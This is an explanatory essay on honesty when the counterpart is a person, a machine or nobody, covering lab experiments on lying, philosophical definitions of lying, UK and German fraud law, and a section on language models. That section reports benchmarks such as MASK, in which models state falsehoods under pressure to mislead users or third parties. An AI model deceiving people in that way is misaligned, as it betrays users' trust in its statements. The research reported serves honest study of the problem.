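# Honesty toward machine, absent or nonexistent counterparts in humans and language models

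## Why speakers tell the truth, and what changes with the counterpart

People often tell the truth even when a lie would earn them money and nobody could catch them. Economists and psychologists study this in experiments that pay participants for making a statement, whether or not it is true. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of one common type and found that people give up about three-quarters of what they could gain by lying. To find out why, an experimenter can keep the statement and the money the same and change the counterpart, the party the speaker thinks she is addressing, which may be a person, a computer, or a role that nobody fills. The same question arises for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because they also send messages to people, other programs and parties that do not exist.

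For example, a participant might draw a card in private, see that it is black, and have to report its colour, knowing that she earns more by saying "red". In one version of the experiment, her report goes to another participant, who expects ten euros but gets eight if she says "red". In a second version, a computer program receives the report and acts for him. He still loses two euros if she lies, but he never reads her report. In a third, the experimenter tells her that no person or machine fills the other role, and her report affects only her own pay. The lie and her gain from it are the same in all three versions. Whether she lies in each one depends on what discouraged her from lying to a person.

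### Four motives

A speaker may avoid lying because she dislikes saying what she believes is false, whoever hears it and whatever follows. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2012), in *Why do people tell the truth*, call this "pure" lie aversion and connect it with social norms and ethical principles, including religious ones, that forbid lying. A speaker with this aversion does not need to know anything about her listener to be moved by it.

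A guilt-averse speaker dislikes leaving someone with less than he expected. She feels no guilt about a lie that leaves him better off than he expected, but she feels some about a true statement that leaves him short. Altruism is similar, but an altruist cares about what the other person ends up with, even if he expected nothing. *Deception: The Role of Guilt* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) also separates "simple guilt" from "guilt from blame". Simple guilt depends on how far the speaker believes she has let the other person down. Guilt from blame depends on how far she thinks he will work out that she meant to hurt him, and therefore on what he can learn.

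Social image concern is a speaker's dislike of being thought a liar by an observer, who may suspect a lie without knowing the truth. In the simple model that Abeler and colleagues fitted to their data, this dislike lowers the speaker's utility in proportion to the probability that she lied, given her report. An honest person who draws the best-paid outcome therefore loses some utility too, because liars make the same report.

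The last motive is norm conformity, doing what the speaker takes to be usual or required in the situation. Unlike the others, it need not favour the truth. Battigalli and colleagues describe the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who wrote that he never lies outside poker but who lied to an opponent, between deals, about the cards he had held. They explain that he felt no guilt because an opponent who expects a lie is not let down by one. One could equally say that Hellmuth was following the custom among poker players.

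### The gain against the costs

A simple formula puts most of this together. The speaker lies when

gain > lying cost + guilt weight × (what the beneficiary expected − what he gets) + image cost.

The beneficiary is the person who gains or loses by the exchange, including a person behind a machine. The bracket counts as zero if the beneficiary gets at least as much as expected, and the image cost counts only if someone observes. The middle term is the guilt function that Battigalli and colleagues use. The fixed lying cost and the image cost are the two parts of Abeler and colleagues' simple model.

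Suppose, for illustration, that the woman with the black card has a lying cost of €0.80, an image cost of €0.50 and a guilt weight of €0.50 per euro the other person loses. Lying to the man who reads her report costs her €0.80, plus €1.00 in guilt for his €2 loss, plus €0.50 for what he may think of her, for a total of €2.30. If she lies to the program acting for him and nobody reads the record, the image cost drops out and the lie costs €1.80. If she lies to the empty seat, only the lying cost of €0.80 remains.

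If "red" earns her 1.5 more than "black", she tells the truth to the man and to the program and lies to the empty seat. If it earns her 2, she lies to the program too and tells the truth only to the man, although nothing about her has changed. She would tell all three the truth at a gain of 0.5 and lie to all three at a gain of 3, so an experimenter who picked either sum would wrongly conclude that she does not care who the counterpart is. In a group of people who need different gains before they will lie, the share of liars rises gradually with the gain, but the choice of stakes can still hide or reveal a difference between counterparts.

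The formula uses the same lying cost for every counterpart. This follows from the definition of lie aversion and is not an established fact about people. López-Pérez and Spiegelman considered having participants send messages to the experimenter, which would have made receivers unnecessary. They decided against it, partly because, as they remark in a footnote, the degree of lie aversion might depend on the recipient's status.

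### Which motives survive

Five kinds of counterpart cover most of the cases that matter. The entries below follow from the definitions of the motives, not from measurements.

| Counterpart | Lie aversion | Guilt aversion | Social image concern | Norm conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who reads the message and knows what is at stake | Survives | Survives, if the lie leaves him short | Survives | Usually favours truth, but not in poker |
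| A person who never learns of the message | Survives | Survives, if he expected something anyway | Survives only toward an onlooker | Either way |
| A machine with a beneficiary | Survives | Survives, toward the beneficiary | Survives only if a person may read the record | Either way |
| A machine without a beneficiary | Survives | Drops out | Survives only if a person may read the record | Either way |
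| An empty seat | Survives | Drops out | Survives only toward an onlooker | Either way |

A message cannot raise the hopes of a person who never learns of it. But he may have expected a payment for other reasons, for instance because the experimenter described the game to him, and a speaker who feels simple guilt will still mind disappointing him. A speaker who feels only guilt from blame will not, because he cannot trace the loss to her. A machine's beneficiary is often in much the same position.

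Two of the "drops out" entries also hold only if the speaker forgets about the experimenter. A participant who faces a machine or an empty seat may still be thinking of the experimenter, who is nearly always there, pays for the lie out of the research budget and may look at the data. In *Measuring lying aversion*, Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra-Garcia (2013) consider it a drawback of several earlier designs that the experimenter was the "victim" of the lie, because the victim's identity might affect the decision.

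The table lists norm conformity as "either way" because we can't predict which way custom will change the cost of lying to a program. Someone may think that nobody owes a program the truth, which lowers the cost. Or she may see the program as a form that should be filled in correctly, which raises it. In the worked example, if custom lowers the cost of lying to the program by 0.5, the cost falls from 1.8 to 1.3, and she now lies to it for a gain of 1.5. If custom raises the cost by 0.5 instead, it becomes 2.3, the same as toward the man, and the difference between person and machine disappears. Experimenters have recorded more cheating toward machines than toward people, but a lost image cost and a permissive custom explain this equally well.

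Evidence on how strongly norms act in such experiments is mixed. López-Pérez and Spiegelman asked participants how many others would lie. Those who lied whenever it paid guessed 84 percent on average, while those who were honest guessed 54 percent. This gap could reflect conformity, but López-Pérez and Spiegelman acknowledge that it may arise entirely because people tend to assume others are like themselves. Abeler and colleagues shifted participants' beliefs about what others report by more than 20 percentage points, but participants' own reports did not change. However, they were reporting privately, in a setting where people may already have firm ideas of what is right. Fewer people are likely to have such ideas about what they owe a bot.

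### The sender-receiver game

Researchers study these motives with three main tools, and different terms of the formula apply in each. One is the sender-receiver game, in which an informed player sends a true or false message to a player who then chooses for both. Gneezy (2005), in *Deception: The Role of Consequences*, introduced the version that most later work builds on. Only the sender knows what each of two options, A and B, pays. She sends either "Option A will earn you more money than option B" or the same sentence with the letters exchanged. The receiver never sees the payoffs and has only the message to go on when he picks an option.

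Option A always paid the receiver more and option B always paid the sender more, so the message in favour of B was the lie. In Gneezy's mildest treatment, A paid the sender $5 and the receiver $6, while B paid the sender $6 and the receiver $5. In a second treatment, he raised the receiver's payment under A to $15, so the lie cost the receiver $10. In a third, he also raised the sender's payment under B to $15. For comparison, he ran dictator games, in which one player alone chose between the same two options, without any messages. Because senders expected receivers to follow about 80 percent of messages, he carried out the dictators' choices with 80 percent probability.

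| Sender's gain from option B | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | Dictators who chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 91% |

Senders lied less often when gaining the same $1 cost the receiver $10 instead of $1. A fixed aversion to lying cannot explain this alone, since the sender's gain was the same in both cases. At every level of stakes, fewer people lied to get the money than took it when they could simply choose to. Gneezy concluded that people care about others and also dislike lying itself.

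Battigalli and colleagues showed that simple guilt accounts for the order of the three lying rates. Their argument depends on the sender's uncertainty about what the receiver hopes for. Suppose she thinks he may expect anything from $0 to $20, each amount equally likely. His expected disappointment is then about 5.6 if he gets $5, 4.9 if he gets $6 and 0.6 if he gets $15. A lie that takes him from $6 to $5 adds roughly 0.7 to his disappointment, and one that takes him from $15 to $5 adds 5. A sender who feels only guilt lies when her gain exceeds her guilt weight times this added disappointment. So she lies to gain $1 when he loses $1 if her weight is below about 1.4, to gain $1 when he loses $10 only if it is below 0.2, and to gain $10 when he loses $10 if it is below 2. Since more people have a weight under 2 than under 1.4, and fewest have one under 0.2, the lying rates fall into the order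 Gneezy observed.

Guilt explains the dictators' choices less well, so Battigalli and colleagues bring back the fixed lying cost. Some senders tell the truth because they dislike lying itself. Receivers who know this expect more than the passive player in a dictator game does, which makes guilt-averse senders more careful not to disappoint them. Guilt and the dislike of lying therefore interact even in a game with only two messages.

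The dictator comparison is also weak because a dictator picks an outcome, while a sender influences another person's decision and may tell herself that he chose to listen. Behnk and Reuben (2021), in *On Lies and Hard Truths*, replaced the dictator game with a second sender-receiver game in which every message was true. To be selfish in that game, the sender had to tell the receiver openly that the recommended option would earn him €3. They measured how much money senders demanded to send the selfish message. If senders were averse to lying itself, they should have demanded more for a lie than for the unwelcome truth. On average they demanded less, €3.36 for the lie against €4.34 for the truth. The gap was largest when senders handed the message in person to a receiver who knew the payoffs, though this result is fragile because the 114 senders were spread over six conditions. Behnk and Reuben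 think that lying let senders hide their unkindness when they met the receiver. Being observed can therefore encourage lying as well as discourage it, and a machine counterpart may remove both effects because the sender doesn't meet anyone face to face.

A sender can also deceive the receiver with the truth if she thinks he will do the opposite of what she recommends. Gneezy and colleagues therefore designed a game in which the sender's pay does not depend on what the receiver does. She learns a number from 1 to 6, reports a number, and earns more the higher her report. The receiver gets 10 if he follows a true report, nothing if he follows a false one and 3 if he ignores it. Of 36 senders who played 24 rounds, five never lied and five always reported a six. Senders were less likely to lie in the round after a lie that had hurt someone, so concern for the receiver still affected their choices.

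López-Pérez and Spiegelman removed that concern by making the receiver passive. Their sender sees a green or a blue circle and earns €15 for announcing green and €14 for announcing blue, whatever she saw. The receiver gets €10 in every case and knows it, so a lie cannot hurt or disappoint him. A selfish, altruistic or guilt-averse sender would therefore announce green. Even so, 39 percent of 258 students chose to report the colour truthfully whichever it was. A further 8 percent chose to announce blue even after a green circle, and some of them explained that the other person would find blue more believable, which suggests that some concern about image remained.

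Not everyone accepts that a pure dislike of lying exists. In *Who never tells a lie*, Vanberg replicated an earlier finding that some people tell the truth even when a lie would leave both players better off. When he asked these people about their reasoning, the vast majority said they had expected their partner not to follow the message, so they saw telling the truth as the better way to mislead the partner for the partner's own benefit. He then ran two new experiments designed to detect pure lie aversion and found none. If he is right, the 0.8 in the worked example is close to zero for most people, and they should lie far more when no one is on the other side than when a person is.

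### Private reports and promises

A private report task has no receiver. A participant tosses a coin or rolls a die where nobody can see, reports the result and earns money according to the report. In a well-known version described by Gneezy and colleagues, participants earn the number they report, except that a six pays nothing. The experimenter cannot tell whether any one person lied and can only compare the group's reports with chance. If 600 people each roll a fair die, about 100 should get a five, so if 200 report a five, roughly 100 of those reports are false.

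This setup comes close to having no counterpart. No other player loses by the lie or expects anything, so a liar can feel guilty only toward the experimenter. The aversion to lying itself remains, as does some of the concern with appearing honest, because whoever collects the reports may still be suspicious. To vary only the concern with appearing honest, Abeler and colleagues compared reports of draws that only the participant saw with reports of draws made by a computer, whose true outcomes the researchers could recover. Only two of the models they tested were consistent with their results, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to appear honest.

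The remaining tool is a trust game with a promise added, and its usual form comes from *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006). Player A chooses "In" or "Out". "Out" ends the game and pays both players a modest amount. If A chooses "In", player B decides whether to roll a die. If B rolls, A gets $12 with a probability of 5/6 and nothing with a probability of 1/6. If B doesn't roll, A gets nothing and B gets more money than by rolling. An A who ends up with nothing can't tell whether B chose not to roll or rolled and got the unlucky result, which protects B's reputation. Before A chooses, B may send A a message, and many Bs use it to promise that they will roll.

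Unlike a report, a promise becomes true or false only after B sends it, through what she does. Charness and Dufwenberg argue that B keeps her promise because she knows it raised A's hopes and would feel guilty about disappointing him. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, objected that the game cannot separate this motive from a commitment to one's word, because A's expectations rise whenever B makes a promise. He built a different game in which the promise and the expectation could vary independently.

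## Whether a machine or an empty seat can be lied to

The woman who drew the black card has the same lying cost of €0.80 whether she sends her false report to a man, a program or an empty seat. This assumes that she lies in all three cases, but many philosophers would say that she lies only to the man. If they are right, someone who hates lying could type any falsehood to a machine with a clear conscience, and an experimenter watching her would learn little about her honesty toward people.

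The argument for their view goes like this:

1. A lie is an assertion that a speaker makes to an addressee.
2. An addressee must be able to understand the assertion and form a belief from it.
3. A machine cannot form beliefs, and an empty seat holds nobody who could.
4. So nobody can lie to a machine or to an empty seat.

Philosophers disagree about whether a lie needs an addressee and whether the addressee must be able to believe it. A cash machine can safely be assumed to have no beliefs, but that assumption is less safe for a language model.

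### The addressee

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from what he calls the traditional definition. A person lies if she tells another person something she believes is false and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner has still lied.

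Under this definition, the speaker must believe she is addressing a person who can understand her and form beliefs from what she says. This rules out goldfish, dogs, robots and infants. The speaker's belief matters even when it is mistaken, so someone who mistakes a wax dummy for a person can lie to it, while someone who mistakes a human clerk for a chatbot does not lie to him, even if her message is false. To determine whether participants lied, an experimenter therefore has to know who or what they thought they were addressing.

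It is harder to say whether a speaker can lie to an eavesdropper. Suppose Mickey and Danny both think the FBI is listening to their phone call, and Mickey says "The pick-up is at midnight tomorrow" to mislead the agents. He isn't addressing the agents, so under the traditional definition he doesn't lie to them. Newey proposed a wider definition that also covers statements a speaker makes when she believes the person she wants to deceive can hear her. The choice of definition matters for machine counterparts because staff who read a chatbot's logs are in much the same position as the agents.

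Sometimes the speaker doesn't know whether anyone is there. A homeowner wakes at night, wonders whether there are burglars downstairs and shouts that he is bringing his rifle, although he has none. Critics of the traditional definition use this case to argue that one can lie to something that merely might be a person. If so, a speaker who only suspects that the other seat is empty can still lie.

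Other critics drop the requirement that a lie have an addressee. Shibles defined lying as "conscious expression of other than what we believe", which would cover false statements to an empty room. But *Chatting with Bots* (2024), a paper on whether chatbots make assertions, points out that a person can say "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone without asserting it. If she said "Lagos is the capital of Chad" instead, she would be saying something she doesn't believe, but hardly anyone would call her a liar, so a definition that doesn't require an addressee needs some other way to exclude microphone tests.

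### The intent to deceive

On the traditional view, a liar tries to change what the addressee believes, so the addressee must be capable of belief. Some apparent lies don't have this aim. Carson describes a student who cheated and denies it to the dean. The student knows that the dean is sure of his guilt but punishes only those who confess. Carson thinks the student lies without intending to deceive anyone. Krstic (2021) discusses an example in which Pinocchio tells the police that Tony is not in his house. Pinocchio wants them to see his nose grow and work out that Tony is there.

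If these are lies, a speaker can lie without trying to make anyone believe a falsehood, and it seems less important that a machine has no mind. However, the philosophers who accept such lies must replace the intent to deceive with some other condition, and that condition often requires a hearer too. Carson replaces it with a warrant, so the student lies because he guarantees that his statement is true. But Carson also thinks it makes no sense to guarantee something unless one is inviting others to believe it, and nobody can invite an empty seat to believe anything. The same requirement causes trouble for his own example, since the dean already knows the truth.

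Sorensen's account more easily allows for lies to an empty seat. "Lying is just asserting what one does not believe", he writes, and an assertion has to be plausible only to someone with no other information, and that person can be imaginary. A false report of a coin toss passes this test even if nobody receives it, because a stranger who found the report might believe it. But passing the test does not prove that the report is an assertion, and Carson complains that Sorensen never fully defines assertion.

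According to Saul, the answer depends on whether the speaker takes herself to be vouching for what she says. Saul is unsure about people in a totalitarian state who repeat slogans that everybody knows to be false. The case of a participant who reports a coin toss to an empty seat is similarly unclear. The instructions ask for the true result, which suggests that the participant is vouching for her report, but no other participant will rely on it.

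### Kant and the duty to oneself

Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, thought that a lie violates the hearer's right to judge freely. A machine presumably has no such right, so on his view nobody can lie to it. Immanuel Kant offered the best-known alternative, holding that truthfulness does not depend on what the hearer stands to lose. His 1797 essay, translated in *Critique of Practical Reason and Other Works on the Theory of Ethics*, defines a lie as "an intentionally false declaration towards another man". Kant does not require that the lie harm that man, because he thinks every lie harms mankind generally by damaging the source of justice.

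This definition still includes an addressee. Kant goes further in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, where he treats lying as a violation of a duty to oneself. He holds that a liar throws away her own dignity, even through "inner lies" that she tells only herself. If that is the reason to be truthful, it should apply equally to a person, a program and an empty seat. Kant also warns that arguing from the harm lies do establishes a duty of benevolence, not one of truthfulness. Economists similarly distinguish lie aversion from altruism.

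Kant himself saw a difficulty with inner lies, since a lie seems to need a second person to deceive, and deceiving oneself on purpose looks like a contradiction. He also thinks lying is degrading partly because it works against the purpose of communication, which is to convey one's thoughts to other people. A woman who types a false sentence to an empty seat isn't communicating with anyone, so it is not obvious that she is misusing anything. Kant also allows that the hearer's position can matter. If a thief takes a man by the throat and demands his money, Kant denies that the man lies when he says he has none, because the thief knows he has no right to the truth.

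Philosophy Talk's *Kant on Lying to Robots, Part II* reports how three Kant scholars answered a question about a talking robot that comes to the door looking for innocent people to hand over to a tyrannical government. They said that Kant never counted every falsehood as a lie, and that his theory explains what is at stake in speaking falsely but doesn't provide a formula for deciding each case. None of them gave a clear verdict on the robot. The writer who posed the question concluded that misleading it would be acceptable for such a good reason, but admitted that having to lie to a robot would feel degrading. That feeling fits Kant's idea of a duty to oneself, though the writer suspected that it came from the situation rather than from any wrong in the act.

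### Four cases

Mahon counts a false tax return as a lie to a general audience, and false answers at a bank's cash machine as lies told to people through the machine. A false figure on an automated tax form would then be a lie to the tax authority. But a program may calculate the tax from that figure without any official ever reading it. If the taxpayer knows this, it is hard to say whom she intends to believe her. Saul's account handles the case more easily, because the taxpayer vouches for the figure whether or not anyone checks it.

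In *What's wrong with lying to a chatbot?*, Wilkinson imagines a hospital chatbot asking a patient who is waiting for a non-urgent operation whether his symptoms have got worse. They haven't, but saying yes might move him up the list. Wilkinson doubts that the patient can deceive or wrong the chatbot, which has no mind, and thinks unfairness to other patients may be the most important objection. He also worries about the effect on character, because people who come to accept different standards of honesty for chatbots might become less honest elsewhere. If someone at home tells a chatbot the same falsehood for fun, only the worry about character applies, since no other patient has to wait longer.

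A woman who was out on Friday night writes in her diary that she stayed at home. If she expects nobody to read it, this is a lie under Shibles's definition but not under the traditional one. If she hopes to believe it one day, it resembles Kant's inner lie. If she leaves the diary where the police will find it, she is doing what Mickey did on the phone, and it would be a lie under Newey's definition if that were extended from hearing to reading.

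Suppose someone types a false message to what she believes is a test program, and a month later an engineer reads the log and believes the message. Under the traditional definition she did not lie, because she thought she was addressing no one, and the engineer's reading it later does not change that. If she knew that engineers read the logs, she was in Mickey's position, and if she only suspected it, she was in the home owner's. The engineer forms the same false belief in all three cases. Someone who avoids lying in the traditional sense can therefore still mislead people through what she tells a machine.

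### How the law dealt with machines

A summary of the English case *Davies v Flackett* (1973) gives the view that a machine cannot be deceived because it has no mind, with the caveat that this might not be true under the Theft Acts. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, later concluded that it was unclear whether anyone could make a representation to a machine, but thought no special provision was necessary.

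Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006* (2006), a person commits fraud if she dishonestly makes a false representation and intends by it to make a gain or to cause someone a loss or a risk of loss. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and she knows that it is or might be. Parliament also covered representations to machines. Under section 2(5), a representation may count as made if she submits it to a system or device built to handle communications, even if no person takes part in the exchange. The Home Office's explanatory notes, *Fraud Act 2006* (2006), give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. They explain that the wording is broad because a false statement to software is much like a false letter that reaches a mailing system but no human reader.

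The offence is complete even if nobody believes the statement and no gain or loss occurs. Gain and loss mean money or other property, so the patient who moves up a waiting list by lying to a chatbot may well fall outside the offence, even though he has treated someone unfairly. The woman with the private diary also falls outside it, because she submits nothing to any system and gains nothing.

German law has a separate offence of computer fraud, section 263a of the Criminal Code, which Lewik lists next to ordinary fraud under section 263. In the older, unofficial English translation in *German Computer Crime Law*, the offender seeks an unlawful property advantage and damages another's property by influencing the result of data processing, for example through "incorrect or incomplete data" or improper program design. Because the offence as translated depends on how the false data affected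 the result and someone's property, it doesn't require a representation at all, unlike the British provision, which extends the idea of a representation to cover machines.

A civil court in England has also held that a person can commit deceit by lying to a machine. Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* describes the case, in which the carmaker Renault sued Fleetpro, a company that ordered 217 vehicles in ten months through a discount scheme for airline pilots and their families. Renault's computer system received the orders. Renault lost because it had profited from the abuse of the scheme.

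### When the speaker is a language model

The opposite question is whether a language model can lie to anyone. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) argues that ChatGPT can mislead people unintentionally but cannot lie, because a liar must know the truth and decide to violate it, and ChatGPT has no connection to the world through which it could know what is true. *Chatting with Bots* discusses a related "attitudes objection", that chatbots seem to lack the capacity for belief and intention needed to make an assertion.

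*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) offers one reply, which is to call the output "quasi-assertion" and ask what difference this makes to the audience. Passengers learn about a delay from an airport loudspeaker whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement. Ordinary speakers also seem untroubled by the objection. In *Can a robot lie?*, Kneer found that the 399 people in his experiment readily attributed an intention to deceive to robots. This shows how people use the word "lie", but it can't establish what happens inside a model.

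*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids the dispute by defining belief through behaviour. A model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided its answers to related questions agree. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4 percent), and includes a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The researchers then ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A second language model identifies the answer each response commits to, and a program compares these answers.

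MASK counts it as a lie if the model claims under pressure that the rate was below 5 percent but says 11.4 percent when asked neutrally. If the model says 4 percent in both settings, it is wrong but honest. Evasive answers and unstable beliefs do not count as lies. In a check of 150 examples, the automated result matched hand labels 86.4 percent of the time. Among ten models prominent in early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2.

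Anyone who accepts this account of belief will find it hard to maintain that no machine can believe anything. A model that can hold a belief and contradict it can presumably also acquire a false belief from a message, so it could be lied to. One could still object that only a person can be lied to, but that is a separate argument from the one about belief.

Ren and colleagues use a definition of lying close to the traditional one, including the intent to make a receiver believe the statement. But they build that intent into the scenarios and test only whether statement and belief differ. In some scenarios the model misleads the user directly. In others it writes text, such as a press statement, that the user could use to mislead somebody else, so the person it addresses is not the person it would deceive. Their list of dishonest acts for a related test includes claiming "I'm not a robot"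 to pass a CAPTCHA, an automated check meant to keep bots out. Under the traditional definition, that claim is a lie only if it is aimed at the people who run the website.

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) define deception without referring to belief or intention, an approach borrowed from the study of animal behaviour. They call a model's output deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model and would help the model carry out its instructions if a trusting, rational recipient acted on it. They had 18 models play games in which the model chooses A or B, sends a message about its choice, and then waits for the other player to choose. In one variant the other player has already chosen, so the message can't influence anything. A false message there brings no advantage, so it isn't deception by their definition.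 MASK's comparison of statement and belief would give the same result in both versions. The two approaches can therefore classify a false message to an empty seat differently, since that message also influences nobody.

Role-play complicates both approaches. An actor who says something false on stage isn't lying, because she doesn't intend the audience to believe it. Ren and colleagues therefore left out obvious role-play and requests such as "Say that the Moon is made of cheese". They also avoided placeholder names like "ABC Company", which can make a prompt look like a test. Some of their prompts still give the model a persona. To check their labels, they asked GPT-4o a follow-up question that removed the pressure, for example by taking it out of its persona. The model's own reports of having lied matched the labels in 83.6 percent of cases. This agreement doesn't rule out role-play, because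 an actor would also agree after leaving the stage that her lines were false.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined the internal activity of models playing characters such as Darwin. They used a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by that activity, and scaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. After training on 300 answers in a character's voice, Llama 3.3 70B took on the character's identity in 98 percent of tests. But the scores of falsehoods the character would have believed, such as that the ether transmits light, rose by only 0.05. A more thorough form of character training raised them by 0.124. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probe may track something like coherence or how likely a statement is to appear, and they use "belief" only as shorthand.

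If the probe does track something like belief, a role-playing model usually contradicts its beliefs just as a lying model does, so we can't tell the two apart by the contradiction alone. We also need to know whether the model was presenting its words as true to someone, which depends partly on whether it found the scenario believable. A model that reports a false number to an empty seat may be lying, or it may have taken the empty seat as a sign that it was playing a game.

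## Human honesty when the message reaches nobody

A participant who gives up money to tell the truth in a private report task has no listener to be honest with, unless she counts the experimenter as one.

### Die rolls without a listener

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) gave students in Zurich the die task described earlier, paying one Swiss franc (about 80 US cents) per point and nothing for a six. They added the task to the end of other experiments and explained that the roll set the payment for filling in a questionnaire. The researchers stayed out of the room. They invited participants to roll several times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but only the first roll counted, so the number left showing didn't reveal whether a participant had lied.

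The table shows the percentage of people who claimed each payment. It includes results from a version without a die, in which participants chose a payment, and from students who took part a second time.

| Payment claimed (francs) | Expected from honest rolls | First time (389 people) | Second time (111 people) | No die (34 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
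| 2 | 16.7% | 11.6% | 5.4% | 0% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 12.6% | 9.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 27.2% | 25.2% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 35.0% | 52.3% | 85.3% |

If all 389 first-time participants had reported honestly, about 65 would have claimed each of the six payoffs. Instead, 106 claimed four francs and 136 claimed five, together about 112 more than fair dice would produce. So at least about 29 percent must have lied. The share willing to lie is larger, because some of those people rolled a five and had no need to lie.

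Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated how many people were honest whatever they rolled from the 6.4 percent who claimed nothing. Presumably only honest people who rolled a six did that. One honest person in six rolls a six, so the honest share is about 6 × 6.4, or 39 percent. A similar calculation gives the largest possible share of people who always claim the maximum, five francs. Five-franc claims exceeded the one in six expected from honest reporting by 18.3 percentage points. A sixth of the people who always claim five actually roll a five, so multiplying the excess by 6/5 gives their largest possible share, 22 percent.

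The estimate of 39 percent is an upper limit. It assumes that nobody claims less than they rolled, but some people do when little money is at stake, apparently to look honest. It also depends on only 25 people who claimed nothing, so chance could easily have moved it by ten points.

Modesty explains only a little of the restraint. When there was no die to roll, 29 of 34 people took all five francs, so most people will take the full amount if no rule requires them to take less. With a die, many claimed four francs, which is odd if they were lying for money, since they could have claimed five just as easily. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi call this partial lying and think people do it to disguise the lie.

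Students lied more the second time they took part. Among the 111 who returned, the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52 to 77 percent, and the estimated honest share on the second visit was 27 percent. But the first-visit claims of students who claimed three francs or less on their second visit were spread almost evenly, as honest people's would be. Some people therefore seem to have been honest both times, while others learned that they could take more.

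### What the pooled studies add

Abeler and colleagues combined 429 versions of such tasks, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. Some studies used coins and others used dice or coloured balls, so the researchers converted every report to a common scale. On this scale, −1 is the lowest possible payment, 0 is the average payment if everyone reported honestly, and 1 is the highest possible payment. For example, if a die pays from zero to five francs, honest reports average 2.5 francs, so a claim of four francs scores 0.6.

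The Zurich first-timers claimed 3.52 francs on average, or about 0.41 on this scale. The average across all the studies was lower, at 0.234. In a coin-toss study, a score of 0.234 would mean that 617 of 1,000 people claimed the winning side. About 500 would have won honestly, so about 117 of the other 500, or 23 percent, would have lied.

Abeler and colleagues compare this restraint with generosity. When such a task pays up to $1, participants leave about 38 cents unclaimed on average. Participants in dictator games give away about 28 cents of each dollar. People therefore give up more money to report honestly, or to look honest, than they typically give to a stranger.

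Higher stakes made almost no difference to what people reported. The maximum gain from misreporting ranged from a few cents to $50, yet Abeler and colleagues found that an extra dollar changed the average score by only −0.005 across studies and 0.003 across versions within a study. This doesn't fit well with the simple idea that people lie once the gain outweighs a fixed aversion to lying, because more people should then lie as the gain grows. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had found much the same pattern after tripling the payments. They suggest that a larger gain may make the lie feel worse, which would cancel out the extra temptation.

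Abeler and colleagues tested in a further experiment whether suspicion matters when no other player hears the report. Participants drew a chip marked 4 or 10 from an envelope, reported its number, and were paid the number they reported in pounds. Of the 50 chips, 5 were marked 10 for one group and 30 for the other. The researchers recruited 146 people for the first group and 328 for the second, so that about 131 people in each could be expected to draw a 4.

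When 10s were rare, 80 people reported a 4, so about 51 of the 131 (39 percent) had falsely reported a 4 as a 10. When 10s were common, only 43 people reported a 4, so about 88 (67 percent) had lied. The lie earned £6 in both groups, and someone who minds only the lie itself should not care how many other chips are marked 10.

A person who minds looking like a liar should care how rare a 10 is. When 10s were rare, 66 people claimed to have drawn one, but only about 15 would be expected to have done so, which means roughly three-quarters of the claims were false. When 10s were common, 285 people claimed one and about 197 would be expected to have drawn one, so less than a third of the claims were false. Reporting a 10 therefore looked much more suspicious when 10s were rare, and fewer people were willing to report one.

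Other motives, such as the dislike of inequality or disappointment that Abeler and colleagues mention, could produce the same result. Copying others is a less likely explanation, because participants' reports did not follow their beliefs about what others had reported. But the experiment that tested this could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points, so a weak tendency to copy is still possible.

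### A listener whom the lie cannot hurt

In the test of pure lie aversion by López-Pérez and Spiegelman, somebody receives the message, but it can't cost the receiver anything. As already described, 39 percent of the students were honest about both colours, even though they earned €1 less for announcing blue than for announcing green.

López-Pérez and Spiegelman also tested whether people tell the truth because the receiver expects it. They told participants in half the sessions that the circle had a 75 percent chance of being blue, and those in the other half that the chance was 25 percent. A receiver who expects blue has more reason to doubt an announcement of green. If senders mind lying less when the receiver already expects a lie, they should lie more in the sessions where blue was likely. Honesty rates were almost identical, at 39.4 and 38.1 percent.

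The same sessions also provide a rough test of social image concern. Given the students' choices, about 63 percent of green announcements would have been lies in the sessions where blue was likely, compared with 17 percent where it was unlikely. A sender who dislikes being suspected of lying should therefore lie less where blue was likely. In those sessions, 65 of 132 students (49 percent) chose to announce green after a blue circle, compared with 72 of 126 (57 percent) in the others. The difference is in the same direction as the one Abeler and colleagues found with the chips, but it is much smaller and could easily be due to chance.

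When blue was likely, 11.4 percent of people announced blue regardless of what they saw, apparently to be believed, compared with 4.8 percent when it wasn't.

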